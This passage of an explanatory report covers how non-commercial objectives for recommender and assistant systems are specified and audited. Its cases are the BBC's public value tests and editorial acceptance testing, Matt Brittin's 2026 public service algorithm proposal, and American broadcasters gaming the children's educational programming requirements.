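# Specifying and auditing non-commercial objectives for recommender and assistant systems

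## Objectives, proxies and the public service remit

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as news articles, videos or social media posts, from a large stock and ranks them for a particular user. An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Engineers build both by optimization, which means choosing a quantity, called the objective, and adjusting the system to increase it. In most commercial recommenders the objective is some form of engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, viewing time and return visits that the operator takes as a sign of value. A non-commercial objective replaces engagement with something else, such as how well a service informs citizens.

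Someone has to turn a non-commercial aim into a quantity that a machine can compute, and someone outside the organisation has to be able to check that the system serves that aim. Public service broadcasters, which have a legal duty to serve society, faced both problems long before they used recommenders, and much of the evidence comes from them.

### How recommenders and assistants acquire an objective

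*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-step design that many current recommenders share. Candidate selection narrows up to billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Scoring gives each candidate a number and keeps those with the highest. Re-ranking then compares the remaining items with one another, for instance to avoid showing ten stories on one topic.

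An objective can enter at candidate selection, scoring or re-ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the social network X gathers some 1,700 candidate posts whenever a user opens the main feed. X uses models of users' interests and interactions to find posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a post unlike anything the user has reacted to may never reach scoring, even if it would have scored highly. In scoring, a model predicts how likely the user is to click, reply or share, and a formula combines the predictions. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, from deciding how much the reaction counts, which is a judgement by the platform. Re-ranking is the natural place for goals such as diversity, which concern the whole list rather than a single article.

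An organisation also states its objectives outside the ranking formula. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and distinguished four levels of objectives: the terms in the ranking formula, the measures used to decide whether to launch a feature after a test of a week or two, the measures teams are accountable for over six to twelve months, and the company's goals. A platform can therefore include a quality score in its formula but still launch only the changes that raise clicks.

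Developers of assistants usually start from a language model that can already produce text and tune it on judgements of its answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, adapted the method for the Chinese short-video service Kuaishou and set out its steps. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward function, which gives any answer a score r. They then adjust the model to maximize

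average r − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β controls how strongly the procedure holds the model to its earlier behaviour. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, tunes the model on the pairs without fitting a separate reward function. Another language model can also take the place of the human judges. The objective lies in the judgements, so a change in who judges, or in what the instructions ask of them, changes what the assistant learns to do.

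### Why engagement became the default

Engagement data are easy to collect, available immediately and cover every user. Direct answers about value are scarce. Kuaishou asks viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and Li and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, whereas the system records watch time for every view. Other outcomes take time to appear. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for recommending podcasts that people will return to over two months. Waiting two months for each result would make learning slow, so the system predicts the late outcome from early signs. In an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a system, it beat methods that optimize short-term proxies.

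Ranking by predicted engagement also keeps people on a platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the normal feeds in such experiments rank posts on many factors besides engagement, so the difference does not measure the effect of engagement ranking alone.

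The most clicked item can differ from the most valued one. In an invented example, a news site shows two items to 1,000 people each, and a week later asks everyone who clicked whether the item was worth their time.

| Item | Clicks | "Worth my time", a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity quiz | 120 | 30 |
| Guide to new rent rules | 60 | 45 |

A system trained on clicks ranks the quiz first, by two to one, but the guide scores higher on the later answers, 45 to 30. Clicks are a proxy here, a measurable quantity that stands in for the site's objective.

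Similar gaps appear in real data. *Multi-Faceted Ranking of News Articles using Post-Read Actions* (2012) reports very low correlations between how often readers clicked an article and how often they shared or commented on it. Viewing time has the same weakness. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a study of 86,402 app sessions in which duration predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic a session felt. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered audit of Twitter, found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking chose for them. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who engaged with low-quality posts while wanting better ones.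 They had selected participants who showed this gap, so the study cannot establish how common it is.

People's answers can provide information that their behaviour doesn't. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people's guesses about films correlated at 0.69 with the ratings they gave at least thirty days later, compared with 0.55 and 0.44 for the predictions of two recommenders. But stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, angry and partisan content decreased, but content that agreed with users' existing views may have increased.

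### Public value and the remit

Even a perfect record of what users value a week later would leave out how a service affects everyone else. A resident who never opens the local news still benefits if reporters watch the council. The idea of public value includes these wider benefits. According to ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, it arose in the mid-1990s from a search for a strategy to guide public managers. Mark Moore of the Harvard Kennedy School developed the idea and wrote about it in *Creating Public Value* (1995).

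A later teaching note with the same title, by Moore, Moore and colleagues (2020), summarises the account. A company answers to customers who spend their own money, but a public body spends taxpayers' money, so the public judges the value of its work through democratic politics, which the note calls imperfect. Public value includes individual welfare and conditions that people can only have together, such as social cohesion and fair treatment of groups. The note also separates outputs from outcomes. A school's lessons, tests and meals are outputs, and adults who can learn and take part in civic life are the outcome. Computers can count outputs far more easily than outcomes. For a broadcaster, the number of science programmes on the home page is an output, and a public that understands more science is an outcome.

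Under the strategic triangle, the theory's central device, a plan must aim at something valuable, be feasible for the organisation, and have the support of those who authorize and pay for it. A measure of public value for a recommender can fail any of these tests. It may capture the wrong thing, need labels that are too expensive to obtain, or come from engineers who were not authorized to define the public interest.

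For public service broadcasters, part of that authorization comes from a remit, the duties that law or charter gives them, such as the BBC's mission to inform, educate and entertain. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend?* (2022), which rests partly on interviews with BBC staff and six other European broadcasters, lists the values common to such remits as universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation. The broadcasters cared more about their recommenders reaching a wider range of people than about maximizing time on the product. The values in these remits are not quantities, and several conflict. For example, recommending programmes that few people would have chosen may serve diversity but make it harder to offer something that everyone will use, as universality requires.

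### Weighted sums, constraints and labels

Engineers can put such a goal into a system as a term in a weighted sum, as a constraint, or by way of a label on each item. The weighted sum is the usual scoring formula:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a prediction, such as the probability of a click, and each w is the weight the operator gives it. In the weights X published in 2023, a reply counted for 13.5, a repost for 1.0 and a like for 0.5; in August 2026 X published a reply weight of 5.0. Li and Gao stress that in a sum, more of one term can make up for less of any other. Under the 2023 weights, a 2% chance of a reply added 0.27 to a post's score, the same as a 54% chance of a like.

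Suppose the news site in the example scores each item by its click rate plus w times its rate of later approval. The quiz gets 0.12 + 0.030w and the guide gets 0.06 + 0.045w, so the guide ranks higher only when w is above 4. If the site sets w at 3, it can truthfully say that its formula includes long-term value, but the quiz still ranks first, as it did on clicks alone. An outsider therefore needs the weight as well as the formula to tell whether the term affects the ranking.

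A constraint takes the goal out of the exchange. The system chooses the list that will

maximize p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ, subject to v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ q.

Here n is the length of the list, p is each item's predicted click rate, v is 1 if the item serves the public goal and 0 if it does not, and q is the minimum number of such items. With n = 10 and q = 3, the rule reserves at least three of the ten places for these items, however many more clicks other items are expected to get. The weakness of a quota is that it gives no credit for a fourth item and treats a poor item that qualifies the same as an excellent one. Constraints can also apply to engineers' decisions. Stray and colleagues describe "guardrails" that cap how far any later change to the product may reduce a measure such as diversity.

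Li and Gao simulated one of the softer forms between the two, a gate that scales down a post's score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. At a strict setting, the gate cut low-credibility sources' share of exposure by about 8%, while changing only the weights had little effect or made matters worse. However, the gate did not demote individual misleading claims more than other posts, because predicted engagement carries little information about whether a claim is true.

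That information has to come from the content, usually as a value label, a score for how well an item serves a stated public goal. Paid raters, a model trained on their ratings, or a fixed rule can supply the label. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in ranking. A label affects ranking only when a sum or a constraint uses it, so choosing the label and choosing the mechanism are separate decisions. Some parts of a remit cannot be captured by scoring individual items. For example, whether a broadcaster reaches the whole country depends on who watches.

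### Goodhart's law

Stray and colleagues observe that most metrics are proxies, and that even a good metric changes its meaning once people know that important decisions depend on it. In their example, when test scores determine which pupils advance, teachers begin to teach to the test. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and often summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

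The law concerns measures that fail when people are rewarded for raising them, and it is easy to confuse with a simpler fault, where the measure is a poor proxy even without that reward. Clicks in the 2012 news data had the simpler fault, because they were a poor guide to sharing and commenting whether or not anyone was trying to win clicks. Facebook found a failure under reward in 2019, when administrators outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages for American identity groups. Their main tactic was to repost copied content that had already drawn high engagement. They had learned to produce engagement without providing whatever value to the community it had once indicated, a practice known as metric gaming.

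The two faults need different checks. A trial on a small sample, run before anyone gains from the measure, will expose a proxy that was poor from the start. A proxy that gets worse only once people are rewarded for raising it will pass that trial, so the operator has to keep comparing it with something no one is rewarded for improving. Data from a single point in time may not be enough to distinguish the two faults. For example, an internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users rated posts with very high reach as "good for the world" less often, and as bad for it more often, than other posts. Either fault could produce this pattern.

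Survey answers are also proxies for value. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found that people rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and that users can answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. Because survey answers are rare, platforms train models to predict them, and one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A formula may therefore include weak predictions of answers that are themselves only proxies.

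### Auditing inputs, outputs and effects

In an audit, someone other than a system's operators checks its performance against a stated standard. Auditors can examine the system's inputs, its outputs, or its effects on people.

Inputs include the code, the weights, the training data and the instructions to raters. They can explain why a system behaves as it does, but outsiders rarely get all of them. X has published roughly 615,000 lines of code, and Bekavac and Mayer traced the parts that build the feed back to their sources. At 13 points they reached a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For instance, the code multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by a default factor of 0.75, but the live system may override that number. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. The European Union's Digital Services Act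 requires platforms to explain their main ranking parameters in plain language and gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from the largest ones. The act does not explicitly include or exclude source code.

Output audits need less cooperation, since the auditor only has to see what users see. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's algorithmic feed with the chronological feed of the same accounts. For left-leaning users, the algorithmic feed increased the presence of right-leaning content by more than 22%, and for right-leaning users, it reduced the presence of left-leaning content by 17%. These figures show a pattern but don't identify which part of the system causes it. Judging whether the algorithmic feed is balanced also requires a separate standard, because the chronological feed is only a baseline.

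Effects on people come closest to what public value means, but they are the hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and more people to detect a smaller one. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a new ranking meant to favour "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. An auditor checking inputs would still have found the goal in the ranking formula. The null result is limited, because many publishers say they respond to ranking changes, and an experiment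 that compares individual users does not capture the resulting changes in what publishers produce for everyone.

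## The BBC: a mission turned into tests, and recommenders judged by clicks

The BBC is the main public service broadcaster in the United Kingdom. Most of its money comes from a licence fee that households must pay to watch live television. Its legal basis is a royal charter, which the government reviews about every ten years. The current charter took effect in 2017 and expires at the end of 2027. It requires the BBC to serve all audiences with impartial, high-quality and distinctive output that informs, educates and entertains, and it divides that mission into five public purposes:

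- providing impartial news and information, so that people can understand and engage with the world
- supporting learning for people of all ages
- showing the most creative, highest-quality and distinctive output
- reflecting and serving the communities of all the UK's nations and regions, and supporting the creative economy across the country
- reflecting the UK, its culture and its values to the world.

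Like the values in other broadcasters' remits, these purposes are not quantities, and the charter doesn't specify how much of one the BBC may give up to do better on another.

### Reach, quality, impact and value for money

In 2004, as it prepared for its previous charter, the BBC published *Building Public Value*, a manifesto that applied Mark Moore's idea to broadcasting. It distinguished a programme's value to the person watching, its value to society and its effect on the wider economy. It also proposed judging services by their reach, quality, impact and value for money.

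Reach is the share of the population that uses a service in a given period, usually a week. For television, the BBC counted people who watched for at least 15 minutes in a row. Its evidence on quality came largely from an audience panel whose members marked programmes out of ten. The Appreciation Index is the average mark multiplied by ten, so marks of 9, 8 and 7 produce a score of 80. Impact was a programme's effect on people, judged for example by whether viewers said they had learned something new. Value for money compared cost with use, often as the cost of each hour a person spent with a service.

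The four measures can rank the same programmes differently. Suppose a drama costs £600,000 an hour and 2 million people watch it, while a programme in Gaelic costs £60,000 an hour and 40,000 people watch it. The drama costs 30p per viewer hour and the Gaelic programme £1.50. The drama does better on reach and cost per viewer hour, even if Gaelic speakers give their programme a much higher appreciation score and have nothing else like it. The BBC set no fixed weights for combining the measures, so someone had to decide in each case which mattered more.

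### The public value test

From 2007 the BBC Trust did that job. It was a body within the BBC that represented licence fee payers and supervised the executives. The Trust gave each channel, station and website a service licence that set out its remit, its budget and commitments such as a minimum number of hours of news. Executives needed the Trust's approval to change a service's annual spending by more than 10% in real terms. The Trust reviewed every service at least once every five years.

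A new service, or a significant change to an existing one, had to pass a public value test, which normally took about six months. The Trust's staff assessed the service's likely public value by its reach, quality, impact and value for money. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, separately assessed the market impact, because a free service paid for by the licence fee can take customers from commercial companies and leave the public with less choice. The Trust then published a provisional decision, consulted the public and made a final decision. It could approve a proposal only if the likely public value justified any likely harm to the market.

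In June 2008 the Trust began a test of a £68 million plan to add video news, sport and weather to the BBC's local websites in about 60 areas. Ofcom estimated that the service could reduce commercial competitors' annual revenues by up to 4%. The Trust's staff found that licence fee payers wanted better local and regional services. But the videos would be available only over broadband and would do little for people the BBC's local services were failing to reach. In November 2008 the Trust provisionally rejected the plan because the benefit to the public justified neither the cost nor the harm to commercial media, and it confirmed the decision in February 2009.

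The Trust therefore asked how much this particular service would add, and for whom, not just whether people wanted local news. It also had to compare an estimate in money with evidence from surveys and forecasts of use. No formula converted one into the other, so the decision was still a judgement, but the test required the Trust to publish its evidence and reasons before deciding.

A test could also lead the Trust to change a proposal. In 2007 the Trust approved the BBC's on-demand service, iPlayer, but limited the harm to commercial rivals by cutting how long viewers could keep a downloaded programme from 13 weeks to 30 days.

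The 2017 charter abolished the Trust. A single board now runs the BBC, and Ofcom regulates it from outside. When the BBC plans a material change to a public service, the board carries out a public interest test, which again compares public value with harm to competition. Ofcom reviews the result and can make its own assessment. In 2018, Ofcom required the BBC to test a plan to keep programmes on iPlayer for a year instead of 30 days. Ofcom approved the plan in August 2019 after finding that its public value justified the likely effect on competitors. Ofcom (2026) revised its guidance on assessing such changes, effective 16 June 2026, after the government amended the BBC's Framework Agreement, which sets out detailed rules alongside the charter.

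The change moved the first judgement of public value from a supervisory body to the board that runs the BBC. It also gave a regulator with no stake in the BBC's plans the power to approve or refuse them. But both tests apply to changes in services. A change in how a recommender ranks programmes is unlikely to count as material, even if it affects what millions of people see.

### What Ofcom measures

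Ofcom also replaced the service licences with one operating licence for the whole BBC, which includes quotas for programmes made outside London. Ofcom judges how well the BBC fulfils its mission using four measures of its own: availability, consumption, quality and impact. These overlap with the BBC's earlier measures, as the table shows.

| What it concerns | BBC, from 2004 | Ofcom, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
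| Supply of programmes and other content | | Availability |
| How many people use it, and how much | Reach | Consumption |
| How good audiences think it is | Quality | Quality |
| What it does for audiences | Impact | Impact |
| Cost in relation to use | Value for money | |

Ofcom's *Performance Measurement Framework* (2023) applies the four measures to online services as well as television and radio. It lets Ofcom change the underlying data sources as the BBC's output and audience habits change. This flexibility makes it harder to tune a service to one fixed number, but changing a source can also interrupt the data series needed to tell whether performance is rising or falling.

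Ofcom (2023) lists overseeing the BBC's performance as one of its three roles, along with protecting fair competition and securing content standards, and it must report on the performance measures at least once a year. In its report on 2018–19, Ofcom said it was difficult to assess progress because the BBC had no clearly articulated plan. A year later, it asked the BBC to explain more clearly how it measured whether its efforts to better represent different audiences were succeeding. In that report, Ofcom also found that the BBC was struggling to reach and keep young people, and that people in Scotland, disabled people and people in lower socio-economic groups were less satisfied with it. Such gaps matter because the BBC's mission covers all audiences, and a high national average can hide them.

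Weekly use of the BBC remains high but has fallen. Ofcom (2025) found that 83% of UK adults used BBC services each week in 2024–25. Telecompaper's *Ofcom says BBC still meeting public service commitments* reports 80% for 2025–26 and says the BBC accounts for about 20% of all video viewing at home. Some 77% of adults used the BBC for news each month. These figures measure reach and consumption, not whether viewers understood the news any better afterwards.

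Even a seemingly simple measure depends on a careful comparison. In January 2026 Ofcom corrected its report on 2024–25, which had said that Radio 1 still played a higher proportion of new music than comparable commercial stations. The proportion was in fact broadly in line with theirs. New music is one sign that a station is distinctive, so the correction removed a piece of evidence for Radio 1's distinctiveness that year, even though the station had done nothing different.

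Surveys add evidence about audiences, but their precision depends on sample size. Ofcom's Audio Survey in February 2026 used an online sample of 3,469 people aged 16 and over, with extra respondents to bring each UK nation to 250. By the standard formula, a percentage near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points in a sample of 3,469 and about 6 points in one of 250. A survey of this size can therefore measure the UK audience much more precisely than the audience in Wales or Northern Ireland, although serving each nation is one of the BBC's purposes.

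The main limitation for engineers is that most of these measures describe the BBC, or a whole service, over a year, while a recommender must score each item within a fraction of a second. The Appreciation Index comes closest because panel members rate individual programmes, but it measures general appreciation and doesn't show which public purpose a programme serves.

### Recommenders without an agreed objective

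The BBC publishes thousands of new items a day and uses recommenders across its news and sport sites, the audio service BBC Sounds and iPlayer. By 2023 its recommendations team regarded their output as editorial choices made at scale. The team wanted those choices to serve the BBC's public purposes, but it had no established metrics for those purposes and so no function to maximize.

Three professions shared the work, and each had a different idea of success. Data scientists could build an accurate recommender if someone told them what to predict. Product managers wanted people to find more of what they would enjoy, and judged a product by whether users chose to spend time on it rather than elsewhere. Editors were responsible for accuracy, impartiality, legal safety and the breadth of what the BBC offered. They also tended to favour a common experience for a wide audience, whereas personalization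 gives each user a different one.

Universality was especially difficult because the BBC has to serve the whole country, while a commercial service can choose a target market that is easy to please. The team acknowledged that it had no good solution. A recommender could raise average use by giving heavy users more of what they like, without improving the service for anyone else.

### Editorial acceptance testing

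The team had no metric, so editors had to approve each new recommender before release. Work began when people from all three professions met to define the problem. Throughout development, editors and data scientists logged editorial issues, the rules they adopted and how they put those rules into code.

Data scientists then explored possible methods, relying at this stage on past data. One of the metrics they used, normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), checks how near the top of a list a recommender places the items that a user actually chose. In its simplest form, a chosen item at position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1), any other item earns nothing, and

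NDCG = total for this list ÷ total for the best possible order.

If a user chose the items at positions 1 and 4, the list scores 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. The best order would place them at positions 1 and 2 and score 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so NDCG is 0.88. A high NDCG means the recommender is good at reproducing past choices, regardless of their value. The team therefore also looked at coverage, the share of the catalogue that a recommender ever shows.

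The next stage was choosing a model. A more accurate model might draw on fewer programmes, and editors and product managers from the service concerned decided whether to accept that trade-off. The cost of running the system also affected the choice.

Some problems had a technical remedy. Popular programmes collect more clicks partly because more people see them, and a system trained on those clicks will show them even more. For one of its personalized recommenders, the team used inverse propensity scoring, which divides each click by the estimated probability that the user saw the item. If half of users saw one programme and 5% saw another, a click on the first counts as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and a click on the second as 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. This corrects for unequal exposure but still measures clicks.

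To prepare the test, editors could then audit the available content to see how much there was, how broad it was and how well its labels described it. They also listed items chosen to cause trouble, such as political, legal or distressing stories. Data scientists fed the sample into a prototype, and editors reviewed its recommendations in an internal web tool, scoring each one on a purpose-built scale and adding comments.

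The data scientists used this feedback to adjust the model or add rules, which could block some types of content or raise or lower their weight. Many of the risks came from combinations of items. A comedy clip and a report of a death may both be acceptable, but not side by side, and an old article about a defendant can create a legal problem if it appears beside coverage of the trial. Automated tests in the code checked that later changes did not break the rules.

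The cycle of review and adjustment continued until the editors' scores reached a threshold. The recommender then ran for a monitoring period in which only staff could see its output. The three professions planned its release only if it met the quality threshold for a set number of consecutive weeks.

This procedure can catch faults that no click metric would reveal, and it leaves the decision to people who know the BBC's editorial rules. But it tests only part of the mission. The editors judged samples, and early prototypes drew on a list of content that editors had selected. Editors could tell whether a recommendation was suitable, but not whether audiences learned more or whether the service reached people it had been missing. The team cited earlier research on diverse teams to support working across professions, but had not measured whether doing so improved its recommenders.

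The procedure was also not an audit. The editors worked for the organisation whose systems they were judging, and the team described the rule without stating the threshold or the number of weeks, so an outsider could not tell how hard the test was to pass.

### Clicks after launch

Once a recommender was live, the team measured its success by click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times users were shown a recommendation. The team called this naive. Click-through rate covers a single session and can favour programmes that people already know about and would have found anyway. As an alternative, the team considered retention, which is whether people who see a recommendation come back within a certain time. It expected retention to be more informative than clicks but still to give a limited picture of what recommenders did.

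Editorial approval therefore worked as a constraint, and clicks were the objective among recommenders that met it. In an invented example, editors require an average score of at least 4 out of 5. Recommender A scores 4.1 and gets clicks on 6.0% of its recommendations, while recommender B scores 4.8 and gets clicks on 5.5%. Both pass, so a comparison of live results favours A, and B's higher editorial score has no effect on the choice.

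Judging recommenders by clicks might still have done less damage at the BBC than on a commercial platform, because BBC pages mix algorithmic recommendations with items that editors choose, and in some places an algorithm only reorders an editor's list. The BBC Sounds team aimed for variety across the rows on a page but did not require it within each row. A single row of personalized suggestions could therefore be narrow even if the page as a whole was broad, so a fair audit would have to cover everything on the page.

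In 2023 the team was working on better measures and expected progress to be slow. The BBC planned to hire more data scientists, partly to define public service metrics, and to set up a responsible AI team. It had run isolated experiments in transparency but had no way to show users how it computed their recommendations. Budget savings may now limit this work. Priestley (2026) reports in *Report warns of risks to BBC's tech infrastructure from proposed savings* that the National Audit Office, which scrutinizes public spending, has warned that further savings could reduce the BBC's data capability and delay the replacement of ageing technology.

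### The 2026 proposal for a public service algorithm

Matt Brittin became director-general in May 2026, succeeding Tim Davie, who had announced his resignation in November 2025 during a dispute over impartiality. Brittin had spent 18 years at Google and had never worked in broadcasting. At a hearing of the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee in July, the chair raised the view that he knew how to attract viewers but did not understand the public service ethos. Brittin called this "a very fair question", according to the UK Parliament transcript. He also told the MPs that a few very large technology companies threatened the BBC's ability to create programmes, fight misinformation and get its work to audiences, and that he knew this because he came from that world.

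At the Edinburgh TV Festival in August 2026, Brittin proposed an alternative to feeds that exist to keep people scrolling. According to UnHerd (2026), he suggested a YouTube-style public service algorithm on an "open platform for creativity" that would also carry local news. Satellifacts' *BBC : le DG Matt Brittin, ex-Google, propose la création d'un algorithme* (2026) reports that he wanted to open the BBC to user-made content. A month later he told an industry conference that the BBC faced a "moment of real jeopardy". Pennington's *BBC must be an 'antidote to the algorithm'* (2026) reports that he argued it must adapt rapidly to AI, unlimited choice and declining trust.

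One argument for the platform is that a British service would reduce the country's dependence on American companies, which could withdraw their services or use them to collect data on UK citizens. Another argument is scale. In July Brittin said the BBC had approached Channel 4, a public broadcaster funded by advertising, about carrying its programmes on iPlayer. Insider Sport (2026) reports that he wanted a British "sovereign platform" with enough reach to compete with Netflix, YouTube and TikTok.

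Neither argument settles what the algorithm should maximize. A large, publicly owned British platform can still rank videos by predicted viewing time, and it will be under strong pressure to do so if its purpose is to match YouTube's reach.

Timandra Harkness, who presents programmes on BBC Radio 4, raises several objections in the *UnHerd* article. The BBC would need editorial rules for contributors that go further than obeying the law, and critics already accuse its own journalism of bias and of dumbing down to attract online audiences. Harkness doubts that the platform would win back people who think the BBC sidelines their views, since someone at the BBC would still select and approve the content. She adds that a cynic might see the platform as a way to save money by replacing professional journalists with unpaid contributors. Amateur material is also harder to verify, and its makers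 have little legal liability.

The objection about trust is a prediction that a trial could test by checking whether people who rarely use the BBC start using the platform. The objection about rules is harder to answer, because the BBC would have to either select material strictly, which would make the platform less open, or put its name on material it hasn't checked.

The plan also raises questions of money and oversight. In September 2026, a House of Lords committee wrote to the government about the next charter, due to start in 2028. It argued that new responsibilities must come with adequate funding or an admission that the BBC will do less elsewhere (UK Parliament, *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach*, 2026). The BBC wants a "lighter, more growth-focused framework" of regulation, according to its annual report (VideoWeek, 2026). Yet an open platform with local news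 would compete with some of the same kinds of business that the Trust protected in 2009, and it would probably need a public interest test under the present rules. The idea was still a proposal in December 2026, when the Commons Public Accounts Committee questioned Brittin about opening iPlayer to local creators (Corrigan, *Start the transition early, set a date that doesn't slip back*, 2026).

### Closed and open catalogues

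The recommenders that the BBC team described in 2023 chose and ordered items from a closed catalogue. The BBC had made or commissioned every item, and its staff had edited each one under the same guidelines, so the recommenders did not have to screen for basic accuracy and quality. A recommender that relied too heavily on clicks might show too much light entertainment and too little news, but each programme would still meet BBC standards.

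Carrying Channel 4's programmes would loosen this arrangement only slightly, because Channel 4 is also a public service broadcaster with professional editors and a regulator. Uploads from the public would not go through an editor before publication, so the system would have to assess them as well as rank them.

Scale makes that difficult. Suppose people upload 100,000 videos a day and 2% of them break the rules. A filter that catches 95% of the 2,000 bad videos lets through 100 a day. If it wrongly blocks 1% of the 98,000 acceptable ones, 980 contributors a day have a legitimate complaint. A stricter filter would let through fewer bad videos but block more acceptable ones. Both kinds of error matter for a public body with a duty of impartiality, particularly if the wrongly blocked videos lean towards one side of a political argument.

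Contributors to an open platform also respond to its ranking. BBC programme makers may notice what gets clicks, but editors and commissioners have to approve their work before it reaches the audience. Independent creators can change a title or subject overnight to suit the algorithm, so they can game a metric much more easily. If the platform rewarded videos labelled as local news, for example, some contributors would learn to earn the label with as little reporting as possible.

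Editorial acceptance testing would also be harder to use on an open platform. Its list of difficult items works because editors know the catalogue and can anticipate what might go wrong. On an open platform the material changes after every test, so a recommender that passed for several weeks could fail on the next day's uploads. The BBC would have to keep sampling what users see, and it would need labels for public value that work on videos no editor has watched.

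## Quotas met on paper: children's television in the United States and regional production in the United Kingdom

Professional broadcasters can also learn to earn a label with minimal effort. Commercial television stations in the United States had to show educational programmes for children, and public service broadcasters in the United Kingdom have to make a share of their programmes outside London. Hours and budgets are much easier to measure than public value, yet in both countries some programmes that counted towards the quota did little to serve its purpose. Regulators responded with new rules that closed only some of the loopholes.

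### A duty to educate, without a definition

The American stations were private businesses funded by advertising, but each needed a federal licence to use the public airwaves, and Congress expected public service in return. The Children's Television Act of 1990 made part of that duty specific. Before renewing a station's licence, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had to consider how well the station had served children's educational and informational needs. Stations had to broadcast some programmes "specifically designed" for that purpose.

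This duty conflicted with the stations' commercial interests. As the FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996) explains, advertising revenue depends on the size and wealth of the audience. Children are a small audience with little money, and each educational programme is aimed at only some age groups. A station that showed one gave up the revenue it could have earned from a more popular programme, while a rival that ignored the duty did not.

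The act did not define an educational programme. In 1991 the FCC defined it as anything that furthered the positive development of children aged 16 and under "in any respect", including their social and emotional needs. The FCC required stations to show some standard-length educational programmes but set no minimum hours or time of day. A station could therefore choose almost any programme, show it at any hour and write its own account of what children learned from it.

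### The Jetsons as education

In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, examined licence renewal applications from 58 stations in eight states, the first that had to apply under the act. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) reports that some stations claimed credit for the cartoon *The Jetsons* and reruns of the sitcom *Leave It to Beaver*. A Detroit station listed an episode of a Super Mario cartoon in which "Yoshi learns to have more self-confidence". FAIR, a media monitoring group, recalls a Tennessee station's claim that *The Jetsons* taught children about the world in the year 2000. Some stations bought new educational programmes, but the Center found that they showed them at 5:30 or 6 a.m.

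A lawyer for the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the industry's lobby, replied that the study covered only the first months of the law. She said stations had listed everything that might count because they did not know how the FCC would react. That may well be true, but it also shows what was wrong with the rule, which was so unclear about what counted that the longest application was the safest.

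Kunkel and Canepa (1994), in *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming*, studied 48 stations that applied for licence renewal in 1992. The stations reported an average of about three and a half hours a week of programming specifically designed to educate children. Many of the programmes were of questionable educational value, so the true figure was probably lower.

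The industry's own figures had the same weakness. An NAB survey reported that the average station showed slightly more than 2 hours of educational programming a week in 1990 and 3.6 hours in 1993. The FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995) concluded that none of the studies the agency had received could establish how much educational programming stations showed, partly because several took the stations' descriptions at face value. The FCC therefore could not tell whether the act, which Congress had passed five years earlier, had worked.

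The FCC had begun to respond in March 1993, after reviewing more than 320 renewal applications. Walsh (1993), in *F.C.C. Proposes Tighter Rules on Educational TV*, reports that the commission singled out *The Flintstones* and *G.I. Joe*, which stations were presenting as educational because of their general social themes. It also suggested a guideline of one hour of educational programming during the week and another at weekends. The NAB objected that Congress had rejected quotas. The FCC's statement made the most blatant claims riskier, but the 1991 definition stayed in force. Walsh (1995), in *FCC Urged To Set Standards for Children's TV*, reports that a new study by Kunkel that year found stations still listing programmes as educational when they clearly were not. By then the industry was also arguing that a minimum number of hours would violate the constitutional right to free expression.

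### The three-hour rule

A compromise in 1996 produced what became known as the three-hour rule. FCC staff could approve the children's part of a renewal application if the station had shown an average of three hours a week of "core" programming. To count as core, a programme had to:

- have educating and informing children as a significant purpose
- last at least 30 minutes
- appear on the schedule every week
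- start no earlier than 7 a.m. and end by 10 p.m.
- carry an announcement or symbol identifying it as educational
- have a written educational objective and a target age group.

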